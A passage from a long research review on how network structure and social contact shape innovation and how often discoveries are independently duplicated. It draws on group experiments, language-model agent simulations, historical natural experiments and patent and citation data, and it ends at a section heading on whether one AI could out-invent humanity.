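All seven groups that found both then combined them. If the type of group made no difference, the chance of all seven successes occurring in the same type of group would be about 1 in 220.

To see why the fully connected groups failed, suppose one player finds the mixture that gives A1. The other five see the recipe and its score of 48, which is probably well above their own. In the experiment, players adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials in almost 70 per cent of cases. Once they have A1, they can score 88, including the bonus, just by mixing three portions of it. To look for B1, a player would have to return to the original ingredients, where the best possible score is 48 and most mixtures score far less. Since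 players earned money according to their own total score, each had a reason not to. The whole group advances quickly to A3 and then gets stuck, because nobody has explored the B line. On average, fully connected groups produced their best remedy after only 35 of the 72 trials.

Players in pairs had the same habits, but each pair could commit to a different line before learning what the others had found. If each pair were equally likely to choose either line, all three pairs in a group would choose the same one a quarter of the time, or in three of the 12 groups, which is the number observed. In two other groups, the pairs started on different lines, but the less successful pairs switched to the leading line after contact. Contact can therefore supply the missing part of an invention or cause people to abandon it.

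An earlier experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had found the opposite, that better-connected groups did better on a hard problem. Their participants searched a map for the most rewarding spot and could jump anywhere on it at any time, so a group stuck in one place could escape in a single move. In the potion task, players can't reach B3 without first finding B1 and B2. Derex and Boyd argue that this is closer to real technology, in which discoveries depend on earlier ones. The argument is plausible, but it means the benefit of partial connectivity depends on how inventions are related, which the experiment assumes rather than measures.

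### Real networks and apparent geniuses

Andrea Migliano and colleagues (2020) used wireless sensors to record contacts among the Agta, hunter-gatherers in the Philippines whose families live in separate camps but often visit one another. They then simulated the potion task on the resulting networks. *Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality* (Moser and Smaldino, 2023) reports that the simulated agents joined the two lines much faster on these networks than on fully connected ones. Somewhat more direct evidence comes from the BaYaka in central Africa, who use 32 medicinal plants. A study mentioned in *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture in animals, humans and machines* found that no one person knew all of them, so the BaYaka have different things to learn from each other.

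Moser and Smaldino ran their own simulations of the task with groups of many sizes. Larger groups joined the two lines sooner, but needed about the same total number of attempts. λ in Jones's growth equation was therefore close to 1, with little net loss from duplication of effort. Groups with fewer connections did better at every size.

In the simulations, all the agents followed the same rules, yet some had much better ingredients than others when the two lines met, and the most successful tended to be in central positions. The arrangements that produced the fastest innovation also produced the largest gaps between agents. Someone who saw only the results might conclude that a few agents were geniuses. Large differences in achievement are therefore weak evidence of differences in ability unless people had similar access to ideas.

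Ability also matters. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (2015), Derex and Boyd found that players' reasoning contributed substantially to their innovations, although groups made more complex items than individuals working alone for the same length of time.

### Groups of language models

Nisioti, Risi and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models*, replaced the players with copies of GPT-3.5. The task was based on *Little Alchemy 2*, a game with 720 items in which players start with air, earth, fire and water and combine items two at a time. Fire and water, for example, make steam. Each group had six agents, and each agent could see the combinations its contacts had tried. Because the agents had the same weights, they differed only in their random choices and what they had seen.

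A single agent allowed 200 attempts found about as many items as one that combined items at random. When Nisioti and colleagues automatically gave every new item to the finder's contacts, groups divided into pairs with occasional visits found more items than fully connected groups, as in the human experiment. When agents had to copy discoveries themselves, they often failed, and the type of network made no difference. This suggests that partial connectivity helps only when copying is good enough that full connection would make everyone alike. GPT-3.5 is much weaker than current models, so we can't infer their performance from its poor performance alone.

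*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a simulated world without a set task. Twenty language-model agents start on a grid, where they must find food, can reproduce, and die after at most 100 time steps. They can write texts that remain after their deaths, such as maps of food or rules for sharing it. The same model controls the agents in every version of the world, so differences between versions come from the agents' conditions.

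In the standard version, where food was scarce, populations lasted 1,671 steps on average and agents wrote 5.3 texts each. When agents could write but not read the texts, populations survived even longer, but each agent wrote only 3.3 texts, which rarely built on earlier ones. This is unsurprising, since agents could hardly build on texts they could not read, but it shows that a long-lived population of capable agents is not enough for culture to accumulate. Agents instructed to be creative wrote 9.6 texts each but neglected food and reproduction, and their populations died out after about 108 steps.

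The evidence that scarcity helps is less convincing. The longest chain of texts building on one another averaged 102 with plentiful food and 175 in the standard version. But agents in the plentiful world also had a longer memory, and longer memory alone shortened the life of populations when food was scarce. The standard populations lasted four times as long as those with plentiful food, which gave their chains more time to grow. The chains also depend on a language model's judgments of which texts had influenced which.

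In these studies, a network determines who can learn from whom, regardless of what they know. *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (Colas, Perez and colleagues, 2026) let the rules for sharing depend on what each agent already knew. Ten simulated agents played a version of *Little Alchemy 2* for 150 steps, choosing combinations by a method that predicts human choices well. They could receive at most 20 past results per step. A language model wrote programs that selected which results to send to whom, and an evolutionary search kept improving the successful ones.

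The best program led to 37 per cent more discoveries than the best of five standard arrangements, which included fixed pairs, pairs with visits and a random network. The best programs from the five separate searches averaged 33 per cent more. Some programs sent a recipe to agents who had one of its ingredients but not the result. Others sent news of a failed combination to agents who could have tried it, which saved them from wasting a turn. Several divided the agents into specialised groups and later shared discoveries between the groups, much as Derex and Boyd had done.

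To find out what produced the gain, Colas and colleagues kept each program's timing, senders, recipients and number of messages, but chose the contents at random. The average number of discoveries under the best programs fell from 88 to 67, no better than with no sharing. So in these cases the pattern of contact didn't help unless the right information was shared. Swanson similarly brought the right information together by hand when he linked fish oil to Raynaud's disease.

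The advantage fell to 16 per cent when language models played the game, and Colas and colleagues have not tested the programs on people. The programs also have access to everything that every agent knows. No scientific community has such a complete record of its members' knowledge, and people with secrets or patents to protect might not want to share what they know.

### From small groups to societies

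These experiments provide better evidence of cause than comparisons of islands or cities, but most of them lasted only an hour or so. Their results also appear to conflict, since more contact helped people to tie knots but stopped them from finding the best potion. This is probably because knots are harder to copy. A learner may need several teachers to master a knot, whereas anyone can repeat a potion recipe after seeing it once. Derex and Mesoudi suggest that dense networks may suit skills that are hard to learn, and sparse ones may suit those that are easy to learn and judge. The result with GPT-3.5 fits this, but it comes from a single study of artificial agents.

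Small, isolated communities can lose skills, but players in the potion task never forget an ingredient, so the task leaves out this harm of too little contact. In *Divide and conquer*, Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) modelled both the loss of skills and the benefit of isolation, and found that an intermediate level of fragmentation is best. The ideal level for a whole society depends on how quickly people lose skills and how often inventions require combining separate lines of development. The patent records suggest that most breakthroughs do not join broad fields in a new way, so the potion task may exaggerate how often isolation helps.

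It also gives players less reason to explore than scientists have. A player who copies the leading remedy gets the same score as its inventor, but a scientist who repeats a published discovery gets little credit. Hadamard, for example, left questions that others had begun to pursue. Competition for priority may therefore keep some researchers on the second line even when they can all read each other's work. An experiment could test this by paying only the first player to find each ingredient.

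## What happens to invention when social contact changes, 2010 to 2025

In the potion task, researchers decided who could learn from whom. Working inventors choose their own contacts, and those with many ideas may prefer each other's company. A record of who met whom and what they invented therefore can't show whether the meetings helped.

Comparisons between cities have the same problem. Bettencourt and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities*, found that the number of patents in American metropolitan areas rises with population to the power of about 1.27. A city twice as large as another therefore has about 2.4 times as many patents, or 21 per cent more per person. But movement of inventors could also produce such a difference. Suppose a city of a million people and ten towns of 100,000 each start with 100 inventors per 100,000 people. If a fifth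 of the towns' inventors move to the city, it will have 120 per 100,000 and the towns 80. The city will then produce 50 per cent more inventions per person than the towns, even if the inventors learn nothing from one another.

Researchers look for changes in contact that inventors did not choose. Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, studied the decline of Kodak, the main technology employer in Rochester, New York, after digital photography destroyed the market for film. The city's high-tech cluster roughly halved. Between 1996 and 2007, Rochester inventors who worked neither for Kodak nor in photography became about 20 per cent less productive relative to inventors in other cities. Moretti followed the same people over time, so the departure of the best inventors doesn't explain the fall. However, those he followed may also have lost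 investors, suppliers and customers because of Kodak's decline.

### Closing the saloons

Prohibition is a better test, because it closed places where people met but left most of the people where they were. *Bar Talk* (Andrews, 2021) studies the American states that banned alcohol before the national ban of 1920. Many saloons served a particular trade, and some had names like "Mechanics' Exchange". Their customers were often the machinists, carpenters and other skilled workers who took out many of the period's patents.

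Before a state ban, each county decided whether to allow saloons. The ban therefore closed saloons in "wet" counties but changed little in counties that were already dry. Andrews compared the two groups within each state. His main sample included only counties whose rules had stayed the same for at least five years and whose voters supported those rules in the state referendum. This restriction makes it less likely that a change in local attitudes affected both drinking and invention.

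Patenting in the two groups had followed parallel trends until the bans. Afterwards, it fell by 8 to 18 per cent in the formerly wet counties relative to the dry ones, depending on the sample and the measure. In the main sample, the drop was 3.7 patents a year per million residents, from an average of 24. Patenting returned to its earlier trend within four to six years, as people found other places to meet.

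Several comparisons suggest that patenting fell because people lost the conversations they had in saloons. Women rarely went to saloons, and their patenting did not fall. Patents by inventors with Irish or German surnames, whose communities often met in saloons, fell by 9 per cent, while those by inventors from groups that drank more in private hardly changed. The fall in patenting was about the same in states that also banned drinking at home, which is evidence against alcohol itself as the cause. Failed referendums, which left the saloons open, had no effect on patenting.

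Inventors who patented alone were affected about as much as those who patented with others, so people seem to have found ideas as well as partners in saloons. The bans also changed what people invented. Patents in the technology class that had been most common in a county fell by about 12 per cent and, unlike total patents, did not recover during the period Andrews studied.

The main reason for doubt is that the findings changed as he revised the paper. In his 2023 summary for the Cato Institute, he puts the fall in patenting at 13 to 35 per cent. In the 2021 draft, inventors in wet counties worked less with their old partners and more with new ones, but in the summary they kept working with old partners at about the same rate and struggled to find new ones. He also reports in the summary that people who had patents before the ban did not recover within five years, so other inventors produced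 the rebound. Both versions support a temporary fall in patenting, but the size of the fall and the ban's effect on partnerships remain uncertain.

Andrews found no sign that population or migration changed differently in the two groups of counties. His result is therefore evidence that contact matters independently of population size, as the theory of sociality holds.

### Who the neighbours are

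Contact may also lead to more invention if the people nearby know different things. In *How Cultural Diversity Drives Innovation*, Posch, Schulz and Henrich (2026) measured the diversity of surnames in American counties from 1850 to 1940 and compared it with patents. They needed differences in diversity that did not come from prosperity, because a prosperous county might attract both immigrants and inventors.

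The researchers used the timing of immigration. *How Social Structure Drives Innovation* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, explains that immigration to America rose and fell over time, and that counties differed in how much they attracted immigrants. For instance, if many Swedes arrived in a decade when a county was attracting settlers from many countries, that county would gain more Swedish surnames than a similar county that attracted most of its settlers ten years later.

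Rising diversity increased the number of patents and their quality. It also made individual inventors more productive, so the arrival of inventive immigrants can't fully explain the gains. This is some of the best evidence that varied contacts increase the amount of invention rather than only changing its direction.

It is less clear what surnames measure. A county with many surnames probably has people from more cultures, but it may also have fewer people who are related, or a wider range of trades. The paper's title changed from "social structure" to "cultural diversity", which reflects this ambiguity. Posch and colleagues suggest that diversity led people with different skills and perspectives to interact. That would fit the recombination claim, but tracing the parts of the inventions would test it more directly.

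### Working at a distance

If conversation helps people invent, meeting in person may matter. Lin, Frey and Wu (2023), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, compared teams in one city with teams spread over several, using 20 million papers and 4 million patent applications. The remote teams' work was less disruptive across all fields, periods and team sizes. Their members tended to share technical tasks, such as analysing data, and were less likely to conceive the research together.

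These results describe the kind of work teams do and don't measure how much they do. No outside event assigned people to remote teams, and scientists may seek distant partners mainly for projects that extend existing ideas, such as a trial that needs patients from several hospitals. The disruption index's possible bias against combinations could also affect these results. Many remote teams could not have formed in one place, so their alternative was not to collaborate.

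Brucks and Levav (2022), in *Virtual Communication Curbs Creative Idea Generation*, randomly assigned pairs to meet in person or by video, which avoided the bias that arises when teams choose how they meet. Pairs on video thought of fewer creative ideas but were no worse at choosing which one to pursue. The tasks were short and involved a single partner, so the experiment can't show how often remote teams make breakthroughs, but it supports the finding that distance interferes most with the early stage of a project.

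### Science divided by war

The First World War cut contact between whole scientific communities. A leading German chemistry journal reached the Harvard library about 26 days after publication before the war, and about 500 days after publication by 1917. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914 and only seven between 1915 and 1918. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and its allies until 1926.

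Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, found that citations to recent enemy research fell by 85 per cent relative to citations to home research. This figure combines a fall in the share of references to enemy research with a rise in the share to home research, so enemy citations alone fell by less. The estimates imply that the enemy share roughly halved, from about 26 per cent to 13 per cent.

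Iaria and colleagues found that scientists kept citing work the enemy had published before 1914. This suggests that they were not deliberately refusing to cite enemy research, since a boycott should have affected the older work too. The results also hardly changed when the researchers left out chemists, whose work on poison gas had caused the most resentment.

The two sides also began to study different topics. Iaria and colleagues measured the similarity of paper titles with a program based on the contexts in which words usually appear. After 1914, papers' similarity to those from the enemy side fell by about half a standard deviation relative to their similarity to papers from home. It began to recover in the 1920s but did not return to its pre-war level until 1930. Military research may explain some of the decline, though leaving out chemistry again made little difference.

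Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, takes the drift as a sign that separated scientists do not just keep making the same discoveries. This evidence is indirect, because titles show topics, not results. But it suggests that some multiples happen because scientists read the same recent papers and follow the same leads. If so, contact helps cause multiples, even though news of a finished discovery prevents them.

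To test whether separation reduced output, Iaria and colleagues compared scientists who had relied on leading foreign research with those who had relied on domestic research. Before the war, 32 per cent of American biochemists' citations to leading research were to work from what became the enemy side, mostly Germany. American biologists relied more on domestic research. The estimates imply that after 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30 per cent relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on foreign research also produced less work worthy of a Nobel nomination and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents.

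The war disrupted research in many other ways, but most should have affected biochemists and biologists alike. Iaria and colleagues also allowed for changes specific to each field on each side, and checked more than 6,500 obituaries to make sure the scientists who depended on foreign work had not died in greater numbers. The loss of contact therefore seems to explain at least part of the fall in output.

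In absolute terms, output fell five to 15 times as much among scientists above the median in productivity as among those below it. The proportional difference is smaller, because the more productive scientists had more output to lose. Still, the result suggests that ability and access to other people's ideas make each other more valuable. If exceptional people depended mainly on their own minds, we might expect isolation to hurt them least.

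### Soviet and American mathematics

The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. Borjas and Doran (2012) examined what happened when Soviet mathematicians could publish and work freely in the West, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*. By then the two communities had specialised in different areas. In Moscow, Andrei Kolmogorov had worked on probability since the 1930s and attracted gifted students, including Vladimir Arnold, who opened a new field of geometry. Americans did far less in these areas than expected for the size of their profession.

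Clancy repeats a story that Borjas and Doran quote about the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis. Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Then he asked a Soviet mathematician, whose colleagues had done a great deal of work on such problems. This is a clear case of one large community of able people lacking, for decades, knowledge that another had, though one anecdote can't show how common such cases were.

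When the communities met, American mathematicians began to cite Soviet papers much more often. But according to Clancy, the total number of papers and the citations to them changed little. Borjas and Doran found that Americans whose work overlapped with Soviet research published less, while papers by the newcomers made up the difference. The potion task would have led us to expect a burst of new work, since each community had developed lines of research that the other lacked.

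This counts against the view that contact always increases the amount of research. However, university jobs and journal pages were limited, so Soviet mathematicians may have displaced Americans even if both groups learned a lot from each other. In that case, the number of papers would be a poor measure of the number of new ideas. The evidence is stronger that contact changed the direction of research, since decades of separation had left each community with areas that the other had hardly explored.

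### When star scientists die

When a leading scientist dies unexpectedly, a field loses one person while the rest stay in place, which is close to the comparison needed to test the replaceability claim. Azoulay and colleagues studied such deaths in *Superstar Extinction* (2010). According to Andrews, the output of a star's collaborators fell by roughly 8 per cent, although the star accounted for only about 2 per cent of their working relationships. The fall was lasting, so the collaborators did not soon find an equally good substitute.

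A star scientist's death may hurt co-authors because they lose the star's help rather than the star's brilliance. Oettl (2012), in *Reconceptualizing Stars*, distinguished scientists who published a great deal from those whom colleagues often thanked for help. The quality of co-authors' work declined after a helpful scientist died, but co-authors' output did not change after the death of a productive but unhelpful one. Stars also do not seem to help everyone nearby. Iaria and colleagues cite several studies that found no benefit to other scientists in the same department.

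Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, compared the narrow research areas of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar areas whose eminent scientists lived. After a scientist's death, collaborators published less in the area, while people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8 per cent more. These outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

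The outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the star. There was little sign that stars had used their control of journals or grants to keep rivals out, so their presence alone may have discouraged them. Much the same happened in the fully connected groups in the potion task. A very able person can therefore raise the output of close colleagues while reducing the variety of ideas in the field.

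Better papers in one area do not necessarily mean more discoveries overall, because some of the outsiders would probably have done good work elsewhere if the star had lived. The comparison can't measure what their other fields lost. The fall in collaborators' output concerns the amount of research, while the arrival of outsiders is better evidence that its direction changed.

The deaths show that a field can recover from losing its leader, but not that others made the discoveries the leader would have made, as Merton's account of genius would require. The outsiders relied on different sources and took the research in new directions, so they made up for the star's importance to the field but didn't necessarily do the work the star would have done. Researchers have to estimate a discovery's rediscovery rate to find out whether somebody else would have made it, and how soon.

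## New estimates of how often discoveries are duplicated, 2012 to 2026

American patent law refuses patents on inventions that would have been obvious to an ordinary specialist, so in theory it rewards only what others would not have found. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), published in the *Michigan Law Review* in 2012, the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley argued that hardly any inventions meet this standard. He claimed that almost every significant technology had been developed independently by two or more teams at about the same time, because inventors respond to the same new demands and newly cheap materials, and work with the same physics. He supported the claim with the histories of 33 inventions, including the steam engine, the steamboat and the telephone.

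Lemley also relied on the lists by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. According to him, Ogburn and Thomas found that inventors only rarely have an idea that nobody else develops, but a list of only duplicated discoveries can't show how rare the others are. His figures on lawsuits are more useful. He and Christopher Cotropia had found in earlier research that 90 to 98 per cent of modern patent suits are against independent inventors rather than copiers. But owners sue over only a few patents, mostly ones that other firms want to use, and a product can infringe a broadly worded patent without being the same invention.

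John Howells and Ron Katznelson checked several of Lemley's histories against patents and court records, and summarised the results in *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (IPWatchdog, 2011). William Sawyer and Albon Man, whom Lemley credited with the light bulb, made lamps that lasted only a few hours. Edison's lasted a hundred times longer, which made electric lighting affordable. Lemley described Glenn Curtiss as racing the Wright brothers to powered flight, but Curtiss first approached the brothers in 1906, to sell them motors, three years after they applied for their patent.

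In *Lemley Responds* (2011), Lemley objected that his critics had examined only four of his 33 cases and had ignored Joseph Swan's rival bulb. They replied on IPWatchdog (2011) that because all four had failed, nobody had reason to trust the other 29. They had not chosen the four at random, however, so the result is weak evidence about the rest. The two sides also defined "invention" differently, a problem Schmookler had warned about in the 1960s. Lemley counted everyone who worked on electric lamps or steamboats, while his critics counted only people who made what a particular patent describes. The critics' best argument was that the Patent Office records cases of people applying for the same patent, and that these are extremely rare.

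### Counting from fuller records

A rate of duplication requires a record that includes singletons as well as multiples. Clancy brings together several attempts to find one.

The first comes from Hagstrom's survey, carried out in 1966 and published in 1974. Of the scientists who answered, 1.2 per cent said that someone had already anticipated their current project. If the average respondent was halfway through a project, rivals would anticipate about 2.5 per cent of projects before they were finished. The true figure may be higher, because scientists who learn early that they have lost a race may drop the project, and the survey would then not count it.

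Structural biology has better data. Researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and normally submit each structure to the Protein Data Bank before publishing. The bank keeps the structure confidential until the paper appears. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein could therefore see when two teams had independently finished work on the same or a closely related protein, which happened for 2.9 per cent of proteins between 1999 and 2017. These duplicates remained visible after one team published first, because the other had already submitted its structure. But the count would still miss a team that heard of a rival and gave up before submitting.

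Painter and colleagues looked for duplicated ideas in evolutionary medicine by tracking new technical words. A new word usually meant that somebody had borrowed a concept from another field. Of 3,488 words that first appeared between 2007 and 2011 and that later authors reused, 197 (5.6 per cent) appeared in more than one paper in their first year. Some of these papers had the same author, so Clancy thinks 2 to 3 per cent is more realistic. But the method misses cases where people have the same idea and give it different names, as Yule's successors did.

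Michaël Bikard searched PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers, for pairs that later authors often cite together in the same brackets, apparently because they credit both papers with the same finding. He identified 10,927 pairs, and journals had printed many of them back to back. Dividing the pairs by all the papers in PubMed gives less than 0.04 per cent, but this is not a meaningful rate because the method can detect a pair only if each paper has at least five citations and if three papers that cite both are available in full. Clancy could not tell how many papers meet these conditions. The rate would be about 0.7 per cent if one in 20 did, and nearly 4 per cent if one in 100 did.

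The lowest estimate, 0.02 per cent, comes from the patent records that Howells and Katznelson had in mind. Until 2013 an American patent went to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else applied first. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the Patent Office decided between them in a proceeding called an interference. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy gets the estimate by comparing these with about 6.3 million successful applications.

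Patent interferences are a poor measure of how many people have the same idea, because an inventor who finds that someone already holds the patent has little reason to apply. Bikard points out in INSEAD Knowledge that several teams can share the credit for a discovery in science but not in patenting.

Rejected applications suggest a much higher rate. Over about a decade, patent examiners cited 14 per cent of a large sample of patents as grounds for rejecting a later application as not new. Many of those applicants could have narrowed their claims and tried again. In another sample, 56 per cent of applications met such a rejection and 32 per cent never became patents, so at most 32/56, or 57 per cent, of the rejected applications failed for lack of novelty. Multiplying 14 by 0.57 gives an estimate that 8 per cent of patents had a duplicate in the following decade, which is 400 times the figure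 from interferences. The estimate could be too low because it leaves out people who searched the records and gave up, or too high because some of the later applicants may have copied.

A change in patent rules allows a partial test of Merton's claim that publication prevents duplicates. The Patent Office used to keep applications secret until it granted them, which could take years, but from 2000 it published most of them after 18 months. Lück and colleagues found that, as a result, 5 to 15 per cent fewer later applications overlapped with pending ones. So publication prevented some duplication in this case, but not much, perhaps because many inventors don't read patents.

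### Why famous inventions have more inventors

Brian Potter got a very different result in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, a 2025 article in *Construction Physics*. He studied the roughly 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 on a Wikipedia list of those that had a profound and lasting effect on history. Of these, 105 (55 per cent) involved more than one apparently independent effort, and for 72 (38 per cent) more than one effort succeeded or came close. The proportions varied little by decade or by type of invention, such as electrical or chemical.

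The larger figure is generous because it includes plausible descriptions and failed attempts. Julius Lilienfeld, for example, patented a transistor in 1926 that he almost certainly could not have built with the materials of the time, and Wilhelm Ostwald failed to make ammonia by much the same approach that later worked for Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch. The smaller figure covers cases such as the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle each had running by 1939. Potter tried to leave out imitators such as Thomas Hancock, who developed his process for vulcanising rubber only after examining a sample of Goodyear's. But Potter often had to trust historians who said that two inventors had worked independently.

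Even the generous figure is too low to support Lemley's claim that almost all significant technologies were invented independently more than once. Potter found no second effort of any kind for 85 of the inventions, although historians have looked hard for rivals to famous inventors.

Because Potter's list includes singletons, we can compare it directly with Price's apple tree. If the number of inventors per idea follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 0.9, about 38 per cent of the ideas that anyone finds will have two or more inventors. That average is close to the 0.85 that fits Merton's smaller groups, but for the proteins it would be only 0.06. If we removed one discoverer, the chance that someone else would find the same thing in the same period would be about 59 per cent for Potter's inventions and 6 per cent for the proteins.

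Potter suspects that importance partly explains why his figures are so much higher than those Clancy collected, since more important problems attract more people. Hill and Stein's data support this. Papers on proteins that two teams had solved received 26 citations in the next five years, compared with 17 for the rest. This alone is weak evidence, because a finding may get more attention when two teams announce it. But Hill and Stein also predicted how many citations each protein would bring, using only what scientists could have known before they began, such as whether the protein occurs in humans. Proteins with higher predicted citations had more teams working on them. The most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group.

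In Hagstrom's survey, too, scientists with more citations were more likely to say that someone had anticipated them, even after he allowed for how many papers they had published. This partly answers an objection to Merton's account of genius, that great scientists might take part in more multiples only because they make more discoveries. Patents that are more valuable by several measures, such as whether their owners pay to renew them, are also more likely to block a later application.

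Importance may not explain the whole gap, because the studies also differ in how far apart two discoveries can be and still count as duplicates. In the protein data, two teams count as duplicates only if both finish before either result is public. Potter's list has no such limit, and Lilienfeld's patent came 22 years before Bell Labs applied for its own. Over a period that long, even a low yearly rate produces many duplicates.

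### From a yearly rate to a waiting time

Clancy's main interest is in how long we would have waited for a discovery if its discoverer had never made it. Let r be the rediscovery rate. If it stays constant, then

chance that nobody makes the discovery within t years = (1 − r)^t

He supposes that a project takes a year and that a rival has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing first. If the scientist dropped the project, someone else would have the same chance of publishing the result in each later year.

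| Yearly rediscovery rate | Chance that nobody makes the discovery within 20 years | Years until someone is as likely as not to have made it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 693 |
| 0.8% | 85% | 86 |
| 2% | 67% | 34 |
| 3% | 54% | 23 |
| 10% | 12% | 7 |

The 0.8 per cent rate corresponds to the estimate that 8 per cent of patents have a duplicate within a decade. The 10 per cent figure is Clancy's guess for an important idea, and nobody has measured it. If projects take two years and the risk per project stays at 2 to 3 per cent, the yearly rate halves, and the chance that nobody makes the discovery within 20 years rises to between 74 and 82 per cent.

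By this estimate, the 34 years that passed before others rediscovered Mendel's ratios were not unusual. Low rates of duplication also fit how research by scientists on opposing sides diverged during the First World War.

The rate probably isn't constant, though. Better instruments and related findings may make a discovery easier each year, which would shorten the wait, but the wait could become much longer if a field loses interest in the question. Clancy raises both possibilities and has no evidence on which is more common.

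An average rate also hides large differences between ideas. Suppose that 90 per cent of ideas have a rediscovery rate of 1.5 per cent a year and the other 10 per cent, the popular ones, have a rate of 15 per cent. The average is 2.85 per cent. If every idea had that rate, 56 per cent would still be undiscovered after 20 years. With the two separate rates, 67 per cent of all ideas would still be undiscovered, including 74 per cent of the ordinary ones and 4 per cent of the popular ones. A randomly chosen discovery is therefore harder to replace than the average suggests, while a popular one is much easier to replace.

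Clancy compares knowledge to a tree with a robust trunk, meaning that other people would have supplied the most important ideas but not most of the details. There is good evidence that important discoveries have more potential discoverers, but it is still uncertain how much more replaceable this makes them, because the 10 per cent rate is a guess and the measured rates come from a few fields.

### Finding simultaneous breakthroughs in citations

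Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to find important multiples without searching for them one by one. They used the disruption index, D, which we can also write as

D = d / (1 + b)

where d = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j) and b = N_k / (N_i + N_j). As before, N_i counts the later papers that cite a paper but none of its references, N_j those that cite both, and N_k those that cite only the references.

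The most cited reference has a large effect on b, because a paper's references together have only about 2.5 times as many citations as the most cited one. A paper with as many citations as its most cited reference therefore has a b of about 2.5 and can't score above 1/3.5, or 0.29. Li and colleagues conclude that a high score means a paper has displaced its most cited reference, as the light bulb displaced the candle.

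They selected 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 with at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2. They counted two or more of these papers as a multiple if the papers had the same most cited reference. Their examples include the double helix, which they credit both to Watson and Crick and to Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling. Both pairs' papers displaced Linus Pauling and Robert Corey's mistaken three-stranded model of DNA.

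The number of papers per multiple had a long tail, with far more large groups than expected under a Poisson distribution. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in Merton's 264 cases, in 1,434 cases that Simonton had collected, and in 880 from the Protein Data Bank. This is good evidence that some ideas have many more potential discoverers than others, as the large groups in Merton's list had suggested. Li and colleagues also take it as support for Merton's view that discoveries are inevitable, but this does not follow, because Simonton's simulations had already shown that the sizes of multiples can't be used to infer how many ideas everyone missed. Also, the 624 multiples in their own list would account for only a fifth of the breakthroughs even if they averaged four papers each, though the paper's subtitle calls breakthroughs "Multiple, Not Singular".

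A shared reference doesn't show that two teams worked independently. One may have read the other's paper, or both may have learned from the same colleagues. Watson had seen one of Franklin's X-ray photographs before he and Crick built their model. Li and colleagues also describe Turing and the logician Alonzo Church as making the same breakthrough separately, but elsewhere they use Church's work as an example of what Turing displaced. In the caption to their main figure, they write that multiple discoveries "are not independent".

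Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) showed in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* that the disruption index can also miss real multiples. Suppose two teams publish the same discovery, and later authors always cite both papers but nothing older. If neither paper cites the other, both have a D of 1. If the first cites the second, every later paper cites both the first paper and one of its references, so it counts towards N_j and the first paper's D falls to −1.

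One example is the discovery of the J/psi particle, one of the best-known multiples in modern physics. Teams led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting both announced the particle in November 1974, and their papers cited each other. One of the papers has a D of −0.64 but would have scored 0.80 without the mutual citations, so Li and colleagues' threshold of 0.2 would probably exclude it.

Kim and colleagues proposed another measure, which uses a neural network to place each paper at two points in an abstract space. The network learns the first point from the earlier work that the paper builds on, and the second from the later work that builds on the paper. The distance between the points measures how far later research departed from what came before. Two papers that report the same discovery should have second points that are close together, because later researchers use both papers in the same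 way.

Among about 330,000 physics papers, Kim and colleagues found 18,417 pairs that were closest to each other on this measure and had appeared in the same year. They checked 80 of the most cited papers by hand and classed 64 as simultaneous discoveries. In 30 of these, the same authors had spread one discovery over several publications. In the other 34, fewer than half of those checked, the authors acknowledged similar work by another team. The method is useful for finding candidates, but it can't be used to estimate a rate of duplication because nobody has checked the less cited pairs.

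Contact between inventors can produce duplicates. Kang and Bekkers (2022), in *The determinants of parallel invention*, used attendance lists to study engineers from 53 firms who met about every two months between 1999 and 2010 to agree on standards for mobile phones. Inventors from different firms who had attended the same meeting were up to about five times as likely as others to produce similar inventions, though the likelihood was no more than 2.3 per cent. The estimate allows for the documents that every firm received, but engineers who attended the same meetings may already have been working on the same problems.

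If discussion did cause many of these duplicates, they are weaker evidence that inventors are replaceable. When two engineers file similar patents after a meeting, one may have given the other the idea, and the other might not have had it alone.

### Ideas whose importance nobody foresaw

People compete to solve a problem only if they can see in advance that it is worth solving. Clancy therefore thinks the discoveries most at risk are those whose importance few people expected. If the only scientist working on such a discovery gives up, it may be a very long time before anyone else makes it. Zachary's 1977 study of a small social network may be an example, since hardly anyone had a reason to compete with him at the time.

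Potter doubts that this is much of a danger. His list includes inventions and discoveries whose importance became clear only later, such as electrical induction, and multiples are still common in it. He admits this evidence is weak, because he did not separate the inventions that people had recognised as important beforehand from the rest.

A list of successes also doesn't show how long people overlooked an invention. Suppose people could have made a device in 1850, but nobody saw any use for it until 1900, when three inventors built it within a year. It would appear on the list as an ordinary multiple, with no sign of the 50-year delay. Researchers could run a better test with the protein data by picking out the proteins that were predicted to bring few citations but brought many, and counting how many teams had been working on them.

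## The dispute over whether one AI could out-invent humanity, 1965 to 2026

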